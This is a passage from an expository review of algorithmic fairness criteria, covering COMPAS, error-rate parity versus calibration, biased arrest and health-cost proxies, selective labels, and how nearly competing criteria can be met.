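Long also imagines that a high COMPAS score earns a defendant a cash grant instead of time in jail. Equalizing the false positive rates would then mean a higher threshold for Black defendants, so fewer of them would get the money. He takes this to show that equal false positive rates are not a matter of fairness. But a false positive here gives someone a grant they didn't need, and the people with a complaint are those who needed the grant and didn't get it. Among the defendants in ProPublica's data who were arrested again, white defendants were more likely than Black defendants to have a low score. A defender of separation could reasonably ask for a lower threshold for white defendants, which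 would not take the grant away from anyone.

### The complaint of people who would have done nothing wrong

Of the 2,000 people in the court example, 1,150 would not reoffend. Group 1 contains 43% of them (500) but 67% of those wrongfully detained (100 of 150). *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a survey by one of Kleinberg's coauthors, quotes the computer scientist Nathan Srebro, who objects that the disadvantaged group is "paying the price for the uncertainty". The survey also describes a model of Chouldechova's in which a high-risk label leaves people worse off than a low-risk one, so unequal error rates lead to unequal harm for people who behave in the same way.

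Long thinks the demand for equal chances comes from a different kind of case. Suppose the organizers of a caving trip know that 150 people are short enough for the cave, but they have room for only 120. A fair lottery gives each person a 20% chance of missing out, and it would be wrong to give men a higher chance than women. But a court does not know who is harmless, so it cannot hold a lottery among harmless people. It has to act on the risk that each person seems to pose.

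Courts make mistakes because they lack information, but that does not settle who should bear those mistakes. Juries do not know who is innocent either, yet many people would be troubled to learn that juries convicted innocent defendants from one group twice as often as innocent defendants from another, even if the evidence looked equally strong in each case.

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose a principle that can support this reaction. Under this principle, people who are equal in the features that justify different outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their group. The principle leads to separation if the feature that justifies detention is that a person would reoffend, but it supports a single threshold if that feature is the risk the person poses. The two sides could therefore both accept the principle and still disagree about what justifies detention.

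Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, defends error rates on other grounds. In her view, equal predictive value concerns what a judge should believe about someone with a given score, while fairness usually concerns what the judge does. Error rates bear more directly on action because they show how a decision-maker balances the two kinds of mistake. She therefore compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups. In ProPublica's data, the false positive rate was about 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants and about half the false negative rate for white defendants. A court that produced these ratios would seem more worried about wrongly jailing white people than about wrongly jailing Black people.

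But the ratio can differ even when a court weighs the mistakes identically for everyone. In the court example, the threshold is the same for both groups, yet the ratio is 1 in group 1 and 0.18 in group 2. Hellman treats a difference in the ratio as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the algorithm compounds an earlier injustice, not as unfair in itself. Her position is defensible, but the suspicion cannot be very strong, since the ratio will usually differ between groups whenever their risks do.

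Her preferred remedy is more accurate prediction, and she argues that American law permits some uses of race to achieve it. For example, unstable housing might predict reoffending for white defendants but not for Black defendants. A model that includes race as an input could give housing no weight for Black defendants, which would make its predictions more accurate and reduce the inequality in errors.

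Some philosophers have instead revised equalized odds and defend the new version as a requirement of procedural fairness that avoids the standard objections. Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, proposes applying the criteria to matched individuals, so that group differences in relevant characteristics do not distort the comparison. In the court example, an auditor could take 250 high-risk and 500 low-risk people from each group. Both matched samples would have a false positive rate of 11%, a false negative rate of 33%, a PPV of 80% and a FOR of 20%, so separation and sufficiency would both hold.

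The result then depends on which characteristics the auditor matches. If the auditor matches people on every item in their files, any rule that ignores group will treat matched people alike, even if some of those items are irrelevant or the product of discrimination. If the auditor matches on fewer characteristics, the samples still differ in risk, and the original conflict returns. Comparing matched individuals is a sensible way to find out why error rates differ, but people who disagree about fairness will probably also disagree about whom to match.

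In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a weaker condition than calibration, called spanning, which can hold together with equalized odds outside trivial cases.

### Calibrated scores that discriminate

There is good reason to want a score to mean the same thing in every group. In Broward County, fewer than half of women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A judge who detained everyone with a 7 or above would therefore hold women to a stricter standard, perhaps without realizing it. For this reason, Long considers calibration necessary for fairness, provided the judge has chosen the thresholds appropriately.

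Calibration is not enough, however, because a decision-maker can manipulate a calibrated score by leaving information out. In an example from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, a judge wants to release every white defendant while appearing neutral, so he detains anyone whose estimated risk is above 30%. In each race, 20% of defendants would reoffend. The judge uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into three categories, with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%. He ignores white defendants' records and scores them all at 20%. Every score is accurate on average within its group, and the judge applies the same threshold to everyone, but he detains only Black defendants.

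Redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighborhoods, also discards information, but about the group the bank wants to exclude rather than, as with the judge, the group he favors. Suppose that 25% of applicants in a mostly Black neighborhood would default, and that Black and white residents default equally often. From individual files, the bank could tell which half of the applicants have a 5% risk and which half have a 45% risk. If it looks only at the address, it gives everyone a score of 25%, which is calibrated, and refuses them all because its threshold is 20%. If a good loan earns 1 and a bad one loses 4, the bank gives up an average profit of 0.75 on each loan it could have made to the safer half.

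An audit of error rates could help expose the judge. If 40% of Black defendants are in the lowest category, 40% in the middle one and 20% in the highest, their false positive rate is 15%, while the rate for white defendants is zero. The base rates are equal, so they cannot explain the gap. But Hedden's two rooms also have equal base rates and unequal error rates, and nobody has discarded any information about the coins. The coins in room B just have similar chances of landing heads. An auditor who has only scores and outcomes cannot tell whether a group's members are hard to distinguish from one another or whether somebody has ignored their records.

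Corbett-Davies and colleagues conclude that auditors should inspect the algorithm itself. They found no evidence that any organization had deliberately ignored relevant information when building a risk score, but carelessness can have the same effect. One check is to add the missing information and see whether predictions for the group improve.

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that the answer depends on how people use the score. They count a practice as discriminatory only if it makes members of one socially important group worse off than others, or expresses hostility or contempt toward them. In their first example, Ann and Bob use a service that predicts how likely they are to enjoy a film. Enjoying a film is worth 1 to them, disliking one −1, and not watching 0. If the chance of enjoying a film is p, watching it is worth 2p − 1 on average, so they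 should watch when p is above 0.5.

The scores are accurate for women but not for men. Bob watches some films that he will probably dislike and misses others that he would probably enjoy, so men do worse than women. Equal error rates would not fix this. Suppose men and women make the same number of mistakes, but men's mistakes are watching films they have a 10% chance of enjoying, and women's are watching films they have a 40% chance of enjoying. Men then lose 0.8 on average from each mistake, while women lose only 0.2. The example is a good answer to Hellman's claim that predictive value concerns belief rather than action, because these users act on what the score leads them to believe.

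In the second example, a judge sees only a high-risk or low-risk label, and the labels violate sufficiency but have equal error rates for men and women. Loi and Heitz assume that the only harm that matters is detaining someone who would not reoffend. Under that assumption, harmless men and harmless women face the same expected harm, so the labels do not discriminate. That conclusion depends on comparing only harmless people. Among all members of each group, equal false positive rates can produce more wrongful decisions per person in one group than in the other. For example, the bank's 80% test wrongly refuses 10% of all applicants in group H and 16% in group L, even though reliable applicants in both groups face the same 20% risk of refusal.

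### Judging decisions by their consequences

Some researchers would not require either criterion and would judge decisions by their effects on people's lives. Petersen and Novick had turned from parity to utility in the same way in 1976. Corbett-Davies and Goel's version compares the costs and benefits of each decision. A court should detain someone if

risk > cost of detention / benefit of preventing a crime.

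This leads back to a single threshold when costs and benefits are the same for everyone, but the threshold can vary when they differ. Suppose the threshold is 25%, and detention does 20% more harm to members of one group, perhaps because their families have less savings. The threshold for that group should then be 30%. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that such differences might justify separate thresholds, and Long thinks they may well exist for Black defendants. In both arguments, the reason for separate thresholds is the harm of detention, not unequal error rates.

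Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of algorithmic bias reflect the interests of decision-makers, because they define bias as a departure from maximum profit. He thinks researchers should instead study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare, both within and between groups. On this view, whether a bank's lending satisfies sufficiency or separation matters less than how it affects the people who do and do not get loans.

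Evaluating consequences takes much more information than calculating error rates, because it requires estimating what would have happened under a different decision and judging how much each effect matters. Adding up harms and benefits may also be the wrong method for some decisions. Long notes that needless detention arguably violates a person's rights as well as harming them, and that philosophers have not agreed on how to weigh rights when the facts are uncertain. A court that jails a harmless person because the expected benefits to others are large enough may treat that person unjustly even if its estimates are correct.

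The harm from errors also depends on what a high-risk score leads to. The survey of responses to the impossibility theorems describes proposals to treat a high-risk score as a sign that someone needs support, or to stop using predictions in punishment. The theorems still apply to a score that decides who gets help finding housing, but its errors would do less harm than errors in a score that decides who goes to jail. Other scholars want institutions to start from the inequalities themselves and ask which reforms would reduce them. According to the survey, private companies are unlikely to have the expertise or the incentive to do this.

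### What could settle the disagreement

One point of disagreement is whether people with the same outcome are alike at the time of the decision. This may depend on whether the outcome already exists, as Hunter and Schmidt's 1976 objection to Darlington implied. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (Baer, Gilbert and Wells, 2019) uses causal diagrams to explore this. In one scenario, an advertiser wants to show a job advertisement to programmers and can see which websites people visit. Programmers visit a programming site because they are programmers, and do so equally often whatever their gender. Separation distinguishes relevant evidence from a stereotype here, because a rule that uses only these visits satisfies it and a rule that uses visits to a site that merely indicates gender does not.

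Lending is different because the finances recorded in an applicant's file affect whether she repays. Luck that no file could record also affects repayment. Some people who repay were safe borrowers and others were lucky, and the mix can differ between groups, so even a lender who knew exactly how finances affect repayment would usually violate separation. In a simple model with bell curves, Baer and colleagues show that satisfying separation would require the lender to adjust predictions for group and add random noise to some of them. They also admit that their advertising scenario is unrealistic, since an advertiser would normally record clicks rather than people's occupations, and separation would then fail again.

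The two sides also differ over how far to trust a risk score to describe an individual, and better data can narrow this disagreement. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, for well-behaved data and a fixed threshold, more accurate classifiers come closer to applying a single standard to everyone's true risk, within a certain margin, both overall and within each group. If new information separates many of the harmless people in group 1 from the dangerous ones, Srebro's complaint was at least partly about a poor score. If nothing improves the predictions, the group resembles one of Hedden's rooms, and a court can reduce the inequality in errors only by changing its standard.

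The same mistake may also do more harm in one group than in another, which researchers can investigate by following people after they are detained or refused a loan. Long concedes that a high false positive rate may have compounding effects on a community, beyond the harm to each person. If so, each further wrongful detention in that community does more harm, and a higher threshold for that group is justified. Defenders of separation and people who judge by consequences could then support the same policy for different reasons.

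Evidence of this kind would not resolve every case. In the court example, everyone's risk is known exactly. Even if detention is equally harmful for everyone, a harmless member of group 1 is more than twice as likely to go to jail as a harmless member of group 2. Whether this is unfair depends on whether a person's risk can justify detention, or only what the person would actually do. That is a moral question, and the survey found no consensus on it among philosophers or legal scholars.

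## From 2019: when the recorded outcome is itself a poor measure

A court has to check its detention decisions against records of who reoffended, whether it thinks risk or actual conduct justifies detention, and those records are mostly of arrests. If the recorded outcome is wrong more often in one group than another, a score can satisfy separation or sufficiency on the records but violate the same criterion when measured against what people actually did. The best-known example comes from American health care.

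### Health costs in place of health needs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that selects patients for care management programs. These programs give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The study did not name the algorithm or its developer.

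The team had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm uses a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score automatically qualify for the program. If a patient scores between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the hospital asks their doctor to consider enrolling them.

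As a prediction of cost, the score nearly satisfied Cleary's version of sufficiency. As a measure of illness, it did not.

| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost the next year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost the next year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern as the count of conditions. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anemia than White patients. This happens because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, but patients may still have trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, may distrust doctors, or may get less treatment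 from them. An algorithm that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

To measure the effect on enrollment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

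That figure is often misunderstood. It comes from a simulation that compared patients by how ill they were in the year the score was meant to predict, which no algorithm can know in advance. But *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes it as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. The team that ran the simulation also trained new models on different outcomes, and these are a better guide to what changing the target would do.

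| What the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share, a large effect but much smaller than the simulated one. The count of chronic conditions also depends on what gets recorded, so it may miss illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor.

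Doctors corrected little of the bias. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, while random selection among people with the same scores would have given 18.3%. After learning of the problem, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the algorithm to predict an index that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

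Ragnedda and Ruiu describe the original model as "competently predicting the wrong thing" and want auditors to name every proxy and explain why it represents the real goal. This is good advice, because a calibration audit using cost as the outcome would have found almost nothing wrong.

### Equal offending, unequal records

Arrests can mislead a court in the same way. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 defendants. In each group, 300 people have an 80% chance of reoffending, 300 have a 40% chance and 400 have a 10% chance, so 400 people reoffend. The police arrest 75% of reoffenders in group 1 but only 50% in group 2. Within each group, a reoffender's chance of arrest does not depend on their score, and the police never arrest anyone who has not reoffended.

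If the court calibrates its score on arrests within each group, the three risk levels get scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.075 in group 1, and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05 in group 2. Dividing a score by the group's arrest rate gives the true risk, so a score of 0.3 would mean a 40% risk of reoffending in group 1 and a 60% risk in group 2. With a threshold of 0.25, the court flags 600 people in group 1 and 300 in group 2, although the groups behave identically.

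| Group 1 / group 2 | Measured by arrests | Measured by reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% / 20% | 40% / 40% |
| False positive rate | 47% / 23% | 40% / 10% |
| False negative rate | 10% / 40% | 10% / 40% |
| PPV | 45% / 40% | 60% / 80% |
| FOR | 8% / 11% | 10% / 23% |

An auditor with only the arrest data would see much the same pattern as in the COMPAS dispute, with different base rates, similar PPVs and unequal error rates. But here policing alone accounts for the difference in base rates. A flag is much weaker evidence of actual offending in group 1 than in group 2. When measured against actual offending, the false positive rate is four times as high in group 1 as in group 2, compared with twice as high in the arrest data.

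There is evidence of such unequal recording for drug crimes. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offenses.

Wang, Liu and Levy (2020) proved in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* that enforcing separation on bad records can make matters worse, using two groups that are identical except for their records. One group's records are correct, while the other's contain random errors that turn some positives into negatives and vice versa. The people recorded as positive in the second group therefore include some true negatives, so the share of them that a rule flags is a mixture of its true positive rate and its false positive rate. In the group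 with correct records, this share is the true positive rate. A rule that treats identical people alike can equalize the two shares only if its true and false positive rates are the same, which makes it useless.

They tried this on census income data by randomly changing 30% of the women's outcomes and then requiring equal true positive rates. Accuracy fell from 92% to 88% for women and from 80% to 73% for men, whose records had no added errors.

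### Errors that are the same in every group

More conclusions survive if the police miss the same share of reoffenders in every group. Let c be the chance that the police arrest a reoffender, whatever the person's group or score, and again suppose there are no false arrests. Then, as Fogliato and colleagues show,

P(arrest | S, A) = c × P(reoffense | S, A).

If the left side is the same in both groups, so is the right side. A score or decision that satisfies sufficiency for arrests therefore also satisfies it for reoffending, though a score calibrated on arrests understates everyone's risk of reoffending. Measured false negative rates are correct because arrested reoffenders are a random sample of all reoffenders.

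False positive rates are still misleading. People with no new arrest include some hidden reoffenders, whom the court flags as often as it flags other reoffenders. If h is the share of people with no arrest who did reoffend,

measured FPR = (1 − h) × true FPR + h × (1 − FNR).

The group that reoffends more has a larger h. Suppose a court uses the 80% test on groups with base rates of 50% and 20%, and the police arrest half of the reoffenders in each. Then h is 1/3 in the first group and 1/9 in the second, so the measured false positive rates are 40% and 27%, though the true rate is 20% in both. An auditor would wrongly conclude that the test violates separation.

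Equal undercounting would not remove the disparity ProPublica found, however. If the police arrested three quarters of reoffenders of each race, the actual false positive rates would be about 30% for Black defendants and 15% for white defendants, instead of 45% and 23%. The rate for Black defendants would still be about twice as high.

Wang and colleagues state a more optimistic result, that if errors in the records are equally common in every group, equal error rates measured against the records guarantee equal actual error rates. But their proof assumes that among people with the same record, those who reoffended are no more likely to be flagged than those who did not. A useful score will normally violate this assumption, because it gives people whose reoffending went unrecorded higher scores than people who did not reoffend. In the example above, a decision with measured false positive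 rates of 40% and false negative rates of 20% in both groups would have actual false positive rates of 20% in one group and 35% in the other.

### How much error would overturn a finding

Nobody knows how many reoffenders the police miss in each group, so Fogliato and colleagues calculated how many they would have to miss to change the conclusions about a score. To keep the analysis simple, they assumed that arrests capture all reoffending by Black defendants but miss some by white defendants.

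If 12% of the white defendants in ProPublica's data had reoffended without an arrest, the two groups would have equal base rates. The gaps in error rates might still not shrink, because they also depend on the hidden reoffenders' scores. Applying the paper's formulas to ProPublica's table gives the following extremes.

| | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| White defendants, as recorded | 23% | 48% |
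| White defendants, if all hidden reoffenders had low scores | 29% | 60% |
| White defendants, if all hidden reoffenders had medium or high scores | 5% | 37% |
| Black defendants | 45% | 28% |

Neither gap closes, even at the extremes. The gap in false positive rates narrows only if fewer than about 23% of the hidden reoffenders had medium or high scores, and the gap in false negative rates narrows only if more than about 52% did. These conditions can't both hold, so at least one gap must be wider than it appears, however many hidden reoffenders there are. Sufficiency would also fail, because for at least one label, white defendants would be more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with the same label.

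The evidence that COMPAS is calibrated is more fragile. The score passes a statistical test that compares rearrest rates between the races at each of the ten score levels. It would fail if 20 white defendants with a score of 8, less than 1% of all the white defendants, had reoffended without being arrested. This is a worst case, and failing a significance test does not mean that the score is badly calibrated. Fogliato and colleagues think that hidden reoffenders are probably spread across the scores, which would make their bounds too pessimistic.

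They found the opposite problem with a score they built from Pennsylvania sentencing data. The score overestimated white offenders' risk of rearrest, but it would have been calibrated for reoffending if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest and those people had the right mix of scores. In that case, lowering white offenders' scores to match their rearrest rates could create a bias instead of removing one.

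### Arrests for violent crime

Some researchers reply that arrests for violent crime are a much better record of offending. The police have less discretion over these arrests than over arrests for minor crimes. The racial mix of people arrested for violent crime also roughly matches the mix of offenders that victims describe in surveys. Earlier studies found that violent offenders were less likely to be arrested if they were Black, the reverse of what heavier policing of Black people would produce.

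*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested this reply on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, and police had recorded each person as Black or white.

| Offense | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
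| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Much of the gap comes from differences between places. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in the Nashville area, and within each area the rates were similar for Black and white offenders. But Memphis had 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with white offenders. Police may put less effort into solving crimes against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may cooperate less, but the data are not enough to tell which. When Fogliato and colleagues adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the remaining association with race was mostly small, and its direction depended on which incidents they included.

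These results support part of the reply, since they give no sign that arrests for violence exaggerate Black offending overall. But they also suggest that a score calibrated on such arrests could understate the risk Black defendants pose, and that correcting it would mean raising their scores. A statewide score for Tennessee could understate risk in Memphis, and a score for all violent crime could understate the risk sex offenders pose, because so few rapes lead to an arrest.

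The data also cover only crimes that the police know about, and victims reported about two in five violent victimizations in 2019. These arrest rates are for single incidents, while a risk score predicts whether someone will be arrested at all during a period. If each offense carries an independent 42% chance of arrest, someone who commits three has an 80% chance of at least one arrest. At 56% per offense, the chance is 91%. The gap between groups in recorded reoffending therefore depends on how often people offend, which the FBI data do not show because they do not identify offenders.

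### Outcomes that nobody sees

Sometimes the outcome is missing altogether. As *The Selective Labels Problem* explains, a court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if a judge releases that person. A bank can calculate its false omission rate from the people who got loans, but PPV and both error rates depend on what the refused applicants would have done. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden from those that exist only if the person is accepted. Loan repayment is the second kind, so a refused applicant's Y is hypothetical.

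The simplest approach is to calculate the criteria only for people who were accepted, but this can make identical groups look different. Suppose that 40% of defendants with a certain file would reoffend in both groups. In court, the judge sees something not in the file that separates these defendants into two equal halves, one with a 60% risk of reoffending and the other with a 20% risk. The judge releases all of them in group 1 but only the safer half in group 2. Among those released, 40% reoffend in group 1 and 20% in group 2. The judge's harsher treatment of group 2 makes that group look safer, and a score calibrated on the released defendants in each group would give members of group 2 half the risk of identical people in group 1.

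Lenders often fill in the missing outcomes with estimates based on the people they accepted. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes this practice, called reject inference. It usually assumes that refused and accepted applicants with the same file would default equally often. The judge in the example violates the equivalent assumption for bail. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that standard corrections often fail even when decision-makers have no extra information. For example, if every lender refuses people with a certain file, there are no similar borrowers to learn from. The paper proposes filling in outcomes where experts consistently make the same decision, which works if they agree because of their expertise but not if they share a prejudice.

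A bank can avoid these assumptions by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, but this costs money, and small samples give imprecise estimates. If the bank lent to a random 5% of the 320 people it refuses in group L, it would make 16 loans, and its estimate of PPV would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points. A court could hardly use this method, because it would have to release dangerous defendants at random.

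Courts can sometimes use differences between judges instead. Where cases go to judges almost at random, as with bail judges in New York City, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Suppose the most lenient judge releases 90% of the defendants in one group, and 30% of those released reoffend, which is 27% of the whole group. Since nobody knows what the other 10% would have done, the base rate must be between 27% and 37%. The same reasoning gives bounds on PPV and the error rates. To get a single estimate, researchers can extend the trend across judges to an imaginary judge who releases everyone, but they must assume the trend continues beyond the most lenient real judge.

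Both methods also assume that judges affect reoffending only by deciding whom to release. If lenient judges also order closer supervision, the people they release may reoffend less than they otherwise would. The bounds can be too wide to be useful. If the most lenient judge releases only 70% of a second group, and 30% of those reoffend, that group's base rate could be anywhere from 21% to 51%, so the bounds would not show which group reoffends more. Courts usually measure reoffending by arrests, so even perfectly random assignment would not reveal the crimes that the police miss.

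## From 2020: how nearly both criteria can be met

The impossibility theorems show that even a bank with complete and accurate records of who defaults cannot satisfy both separation and sufficiency exactly, but it might accept coming close. Since 2020, researchers have studied how close it can come, and whether it can avoid the conflict by applying different criteria to its scores and its decisions.

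For calibrated scores, the proof of Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem also gives the size of the gap. As before, s₁ and s₀ are the average scores of would-be defaulters and repayers. Let d₁ and d₀ be the amounts by which these averages are higher in group H than in group L. The subtraction in that proof then gives

p_H d₁ + (1 − p_H) d₀ = (p_H − p_L) × (1 − signal),

where p is a group's base rate and the signal is s₁ − s₀ in group L. The left side is a weighted average of the two gaps. For a calibrated score, the signal also equals the share of the variance in the outcome that the score explains.

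With base rates of 50% and 20%, the score the bank derived from its 80% test has a signal of 0.26 in group L, so the gaps must average 0.3 × 0.74 = 0.22. Reducing that average to 0.05 would require a signal of 0.83, far higher than most predictions of human behavior achieve. If the base rates differed by only 5 percentage points, however, the average gap could not exceed 0.05 even with a useless score. Since real signals are usually weak, how nearly both criteria can be met depends mostly on the difference in base rates.

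### Calibrated scores with equal-error decisions

Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, require the score to be calibrated but apply equal error rates only to the decision. They work out when a bank can meet both requirements with the same cut-off for everyone. A decision can come from a calibrated score with cut-off c exactly when, in each group, PPV is at least c and FOR is below c. These conditions are necessary because, when the score is calibrated, a group's PPV is the average score of its members at or above the cut-off, and its FOR is the average score of those below it. They are sufficient because the bank can give each accepted applicant their group's PPV as a score and each rejected applicant their group's FOR.

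Suppose a good loan earns the bank 1 and a bad one loses it 2, so the bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 1/3. With the 80% test, each group has one calibrated score above this cut-off and one below it, so the decisions keep the test's equal error rates. A test that is right only 60% of the time gives calibrated scores of 0.6 and 0.4 in group H, and 0.27 and 0.14 in group L. The bank would then refuse everyone in group H and nobody in group L.

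With this cut-off, both groups' ROC curves must pass above the point where the false positive rate is 1/3 and the true positive rate is 2/3. The curves must meet a requirement of this kind whenever the cut-off lies between the two base rates. If the cut-off is above or below both base rates, the bank can always meet the conditions by lending to everyone or to no one, though that is hardly useful.

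Reich and Vijaykumar's method first finds the best equal error rates that a calibrated score can produce. It then changes the scores as little as possible to produce those rates while keeping the scores calibrated. On ProPublica's COMPAS data, the cut-off corresponded to a risk of about 46%, which is between the rearrest rates of white and Black defendants. Their formula requires the ROC curves to pass above the point where the false positive rate is 39% and the true positive rate is 51%, and the COMPAS curves do so easily. The new scores removed the difference in error rates and remained calibrated for both races.

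The method has several drawbacks. The PPVs still differ, so a "high risk" label means different things for different groups, even though a given score means the same thing for all of them. The method also makes the scores less informative, partly by changing some at random. It works only for a known cut-off. The developer can allow for a range of cut-offs by giving nobody a score in that range, but this makes the scores less accurate and the conditions harder to meet. A lender who could see the original files would have a reason to ignore the new scores.

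In a second experiment, Reich and Vijaykumar designed scores for an imaginary lender, using survey data on about 26,000 American adults. The outcome was whether a person paid their rent, mortgage and utility bills throughout 2016. Using the most accurate scores, the lender would have approved loans for 79.5% of reliable payers with more than a high school education and 66.1% of those with less. Using adjusted scores, it would have approved 72.7% of reliable payers in both groups, and its losses would have risen by 3%. Keeping the adjusted scores calibrated did not increase those losses. But the adjustment equalized only one error rate, and among people who would miss a payment, the less educated became more likely to get a loan than the more educated.

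### What a few percentage points allow

Some sets of criteria can hold exactly. Defrance and De Bie (2025), in *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, examined seven common criteria for yes-or-no decisions, including equal selection rates, FPR, FNR, PPV, FOR and accuracy. They counted a combination as possible only if the numbers in the four-cell table can still vary when it holds, for a range of unequal base rates. They found twelve possible sets to which no other criterion on their list can be added, seven with two criteria and five with three. Separation and sufficiency together require four equal rates, so no possible set contains both. Some possible combinations are still impractical because they severely limit accuracy for one group.

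In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues asked what happens if FPR, FNR and PPV need only be nearly equal between two groups. They divided each rate into steps of one percentage point and counted the arithmetically possible combinations across all pairs of base rates. When the three measures had to be exactly equal, there were 3,640 combinations, all with equal base rates. A tolerance of 10 points raised the number to 199,314. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations remained even when base rates differed by almost 20 points. However, a bank may have no test that achieves any of them.

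The team then looked for solutions in five real datasets, which gave 32 pairings of a prediction task with a characteristic such as sex or race. A computer program that had access to everyone's outcome searched for lists of people to flag with nearly equal FPR, FNR and PPV across groups. The team required 30% of the people on each list to be false positives, to imitate imperfect prediction. In 29 of the 32 pairings, the program found a suitable list for at least one list length.

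| Data and groups | Base rates | Lengths that worked, as a share of everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in New York, men and women | 49% and 44% | All those tried |
| Travel time in New York, four racial groups | 49% to 69% | 5% to 55% |
| Diabetes in Bangladesh, women and men | 90% and 45% | 5% to 10% |
| German exam in Ukraine, rural and urban students | 27% and 9% | None |

These results are encouraging, but the program chose people by looking at their outcomes, so it proved only that suitable lists exist. Bell and colleagues leave open whether a model could find them in advance. They also did not test for equal FOR, which sufficiency requires. In the diabetes data, a list of 5% of patients would leave off nearly everyone, so FOR would remain close to 90% for women and 45% for men.

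In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) tested models with predictive power in four settings where an organization can help only a limited number of cases.

| Setting | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of jail, Kansas | 500 people | White and non-white people |
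| Housing inspections, San Jose | A limited number of 4,500 properties | Richer and poorer areas |
| Support for students at risk of dropping out, El Salvador | 10,000 students | Students much older than their classmates, and others |
| Help for classroom crowdfunding projects (hypothetical) | 1,000 projects | Schools with more and less poverty |

They measured recall (1 − FNR), the share of people with a need whom the program reaches. Before correction, recall was 50% higher for white people in the jail setting, and the disparity reached 250% among the students. The team set a separate threshold for each group to equalize recall on past data, then tested those thresholds on later cases. Disparities fell substantially, and overall PPV changed by less than one percentage point in every setting.

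Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that short lists kept the loss of accuracy small. People just above and just below a high cut-off have similar chances of needing help, so exchanging some of them changes accuracy little. The team expected larger losses with longer lists, or where predictions are much less accurate for one group. Their result is strong evidence that such programs can equalize one error rate with little loss of accuracy, just as Benger and Ligett's exactly sufficient rule for credit scores lost little accuracy. But Rodolfa and colleagues tracked PPV for the whole list and did not test whether it was equal across groups, so their result does not establish that separation and sufficiency can both nearly hold.

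### What a tolerance can hide

A gap of a few percentage points can still be serious. Suppose the bank refuses only its riskiest applicants. In group H, these are 99 people who would default and 33 who would repay. In group L, they are 40 who would default and 16 who would repay.

| | Group H | Group L |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | 75% | 71% |
| False negative rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 6.6% | 2.0% |
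| FOR | 46% | 17% |

PPV and both error rates each differ by no more than 5 points between the groups, so the bank would pass a test like Bell and colleagues'. Yet a reliable applicant in group H is more than three times as likely to be refused as one in group L. The difference is 4.6 points, or 46,000 extra refusals per million reliable applicants. The default rate among people who get loans is also 29 points higher in group H.

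False negative rates hide a similar problem when places are scarce. If a program reaches 10% of the people who need it in one group and 5% in another, the false negative rates are 90% and 95%, which look similar even though people in need are twice as likely to get help in the first group. Rodolfa and colleagues compared ratios of recall for this reason.

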